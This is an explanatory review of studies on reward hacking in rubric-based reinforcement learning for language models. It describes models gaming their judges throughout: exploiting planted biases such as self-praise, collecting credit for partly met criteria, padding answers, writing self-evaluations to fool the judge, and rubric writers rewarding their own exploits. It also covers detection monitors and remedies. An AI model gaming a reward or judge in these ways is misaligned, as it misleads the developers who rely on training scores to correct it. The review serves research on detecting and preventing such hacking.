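Some instructions for writing rubrics encourage minor criteria. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, has a category for "nice-to-have style or extra depth". Suppose a rubric for a tenants' chatbot gives four points for the correct repair deadline, three for explaining what to do if the landlord misses it, two for advising the tenant to keep records, and one for opening with a bulleted summary. In an evaluation, a good answer without the summary scores 9 out of 10, and the lost point hardly matters.

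In training, it can matter a great deal. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r is the answer's reward and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose all eight answers in a group meet the first three criteria and two also have the summary. Those two get an A of 1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The values would be the same if the summary were worth five points, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Once the model reliably meets the important criteria, the one-point criterion decides the whole update. If the same criterion appears in thousands of rubrics, the model will probably learn to open every answer with a summary.

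Something similar happened in ChatGPT, although the reward may not have come from a generated rubric. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality, even though the reward never applied to those answers.

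### Planting a bias in the judge

To see when a model starts to exploit a flaw in its judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5b.

The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge checks the answer for one chosen feature (particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed layout), and b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on this reward and recorded the clean score separately. They counted exploitation as starting when the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

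The table shows the six runs in which this happened. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well. The test scores come from HealthBench for the health runs and IFBench for the instruction-following runs.

| Task | Planted preference | Exploitation began (step) | Early odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
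| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

On both tasks, the model was slower to exploit features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature early if it already tends to appear in good answers. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it, and a developer who checked only the first 400 would have found nothing wrong. Self-praise did the most damage once the model began to exploit it.

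Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. In two further runs, where the bias rewarded blessings in instruction following and a fixed layout in health, the model never exploited it, perhaps because it rarely produced those features by chance. The planted bonus of 0.5 was also large, equal to the clean score the researchers used as the threshold for success, so a model might take longer to find a natural bias.

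### Exploits that nobody planted

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for naturally occurring exploits by training Qwen2.5-7B on generated rubrics for medical and science questions. The judge that supplied the rewards was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

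With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Across all the runs, 36% of the rejected credit was for meeting only part of a criterion that bundled several requirements. Such criteria are therefore a bigger problem in training than one might expect from their small effect on Dixit and Hosseini's benchmark scores.

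Training with a better judge did not make up for the rubrics' weaknesses. When the three checking models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance probably encouraged the model to add material, but the study did not test that by changing the weights, and no human readers compared the answers.

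### Why mistakes among the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why a rubric that separates good answers from poor ones may still be a bad reward. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. The ideal result of such training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, r is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Probability grows exponentially with reward, so the trained model mostly gives answers from the top of the reward scale.

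Suppose the reward ranks the original model's answers from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. If the ranking is right, the trained model beats the original 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers lowers this only to 89.8%, but reversing the best half instead lowers it to 59.5%.

This is a problem for generated rubrics, which are least reliable for comparing good answers. When GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, they gave the better answer a higher score in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as errors.

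Zhang and colleagues improved the rubrics by having GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them. In the fuller version, GPT-4.1 did this four times, each time comparing the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. The table shows the results of training Qwen3-8B-Base on health questions.

| Rubric | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
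| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from a more varied set | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, so the first column may partly reflect its own preferences. But scores also rose on HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria. In longer runs, models trained on the prompt-only or single-pair rubrics soon peaked and then declined rapidly. Rubrics from the four varied pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

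Better accuracy on strong answers may not explain the whole gain. Varied pairs gave better training results than four pairs from one model, even though accuracy on strong answers was slightly lower (47.9% compared with 49.2%).

### Models that write their own rubrics

In some systems, one model writes both the answers and the rubrics used to reward them. Without an outside check, the model could write criteria that its answers already meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns of this risk and also scores answers against a reference rubric. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) ties its criteria to whether the final answer is correct, which works only for questions with a known answer.

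*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses less outside evidence. It trains Qwen3-8B alternately to answer and to write rubrics, with a much smaller, fixed model as the judge. The method rewards a rubric if it leads the judge to score the model's recent answers above its older ones, on the assumption that training has improved them. The resulting model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for training on GPT-4.1's rubrics and 67.6% with Shen and colleagues' repair method.

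The assumption is reasonable only while training works. If the model has started to exploit its rubrics, its recent answers will contain more of the exploit, and the method will label them as better. The rubric writer could then learn to reward the exploit.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar loop began to stall when run for longer. By step 1,000, all the answers received the same reward for 44% of questions, up from 27% at step 600. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such questions. The average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

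One remedy is to retrain the rubric writer when varied answers get nearly equal scores. This method treats the answer that scored highest under the old rubric as the better one and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If every answer has the same score, the choice is arbitrary. The method still beat the fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what happens without a fixed check on the rubrics used in training. Its system keeps a fixed set of basic criteria and uses a frozen copy of the original model to reject invalid new ones. In a human audit of 20 medical prompts, 5.1% of the criteria in the final rubrics were invalid. Without the frozen checker, 39.1% were invalid, and many of those contradicted the facts. Training without the checker also caused the model's score on one medical test to fall to 47.8, below the untrained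 model's 49.3. The trained model still scored well above the untrained one on HealthBench, so a developer who used only that test could have missed the problem.

### What the remedies achieve

Updating a rubric during training helps little if the new criteria are poor. In Guan and colleagues' tests with an 8B model, the average score on five benchmarks was 52.9 with fixed rubrics, 53.2 with rubrics updated by an untrained model, and 56.3 with rubrics from the full system.

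Human judgements that play no part in training are a stronger test, but few of these studies collected them. Guan and colleagues had people compare answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which system wrote them. People preferred the full system's answer overall in 42% of comparisons with the system that used the untrained rubric writer, and preferred the other answer in 28%. Against a version in which GPT-4.1 updated the rubrics, the figures were 48% and 38%. With so few prompts, both differences could be due to chance. People did clearly find the full system's answers more concise and relevant.

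Developers can also add criteria that penalise an exploit once they find it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who noticed that models were writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge and added criteria against this. These criteria target only known exploits, and the model may find others.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the exploit. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so no shortcut earns a reward every time. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently scored answers to separate test questions. On science questions, Claude's score for an 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Dropping similar criteria together worked better still.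 With the medical rubrics, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers did worse than using the rubrics unchanged, perhaps because it pushed the model harder towards criteria it was already exploiting.

Another option is to detect when exploitation starts and stop training. CHERRL's detection agent compares early and late answers without access to the clean score. Its best version estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average across the six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

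### Does the damage last?

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that small changes to a rubric's wording can shift a judge's preferences, and that the shift persists in models trained on the resulting labels. As with the biased preference pairs described earlier, the trained model can keep the bias after the rubric is no longer used, though not necessarily permanently.

The habit of mentioning goblins spread to a later model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's training data and explains that training had started before anyone knew the cause. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the data. In the meantime, it instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid such language in its coding tool, Codex, which suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model.

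The controlled experiments measure persistence only within a training run. Yang and colleagues followed some models through two passes over the training data, and the model trained on the full rubric continued to do worse than the one trained with dropout. Like Wang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues, they do not report retraining an affected model with a corrected reward, so it is unclear how easily the habits would fade. A developer who has saved earlier versions of the model can at least go back to one from before the decline, such as step 240 in Yang and colleagues' medical run, and continue training with a better rubric.
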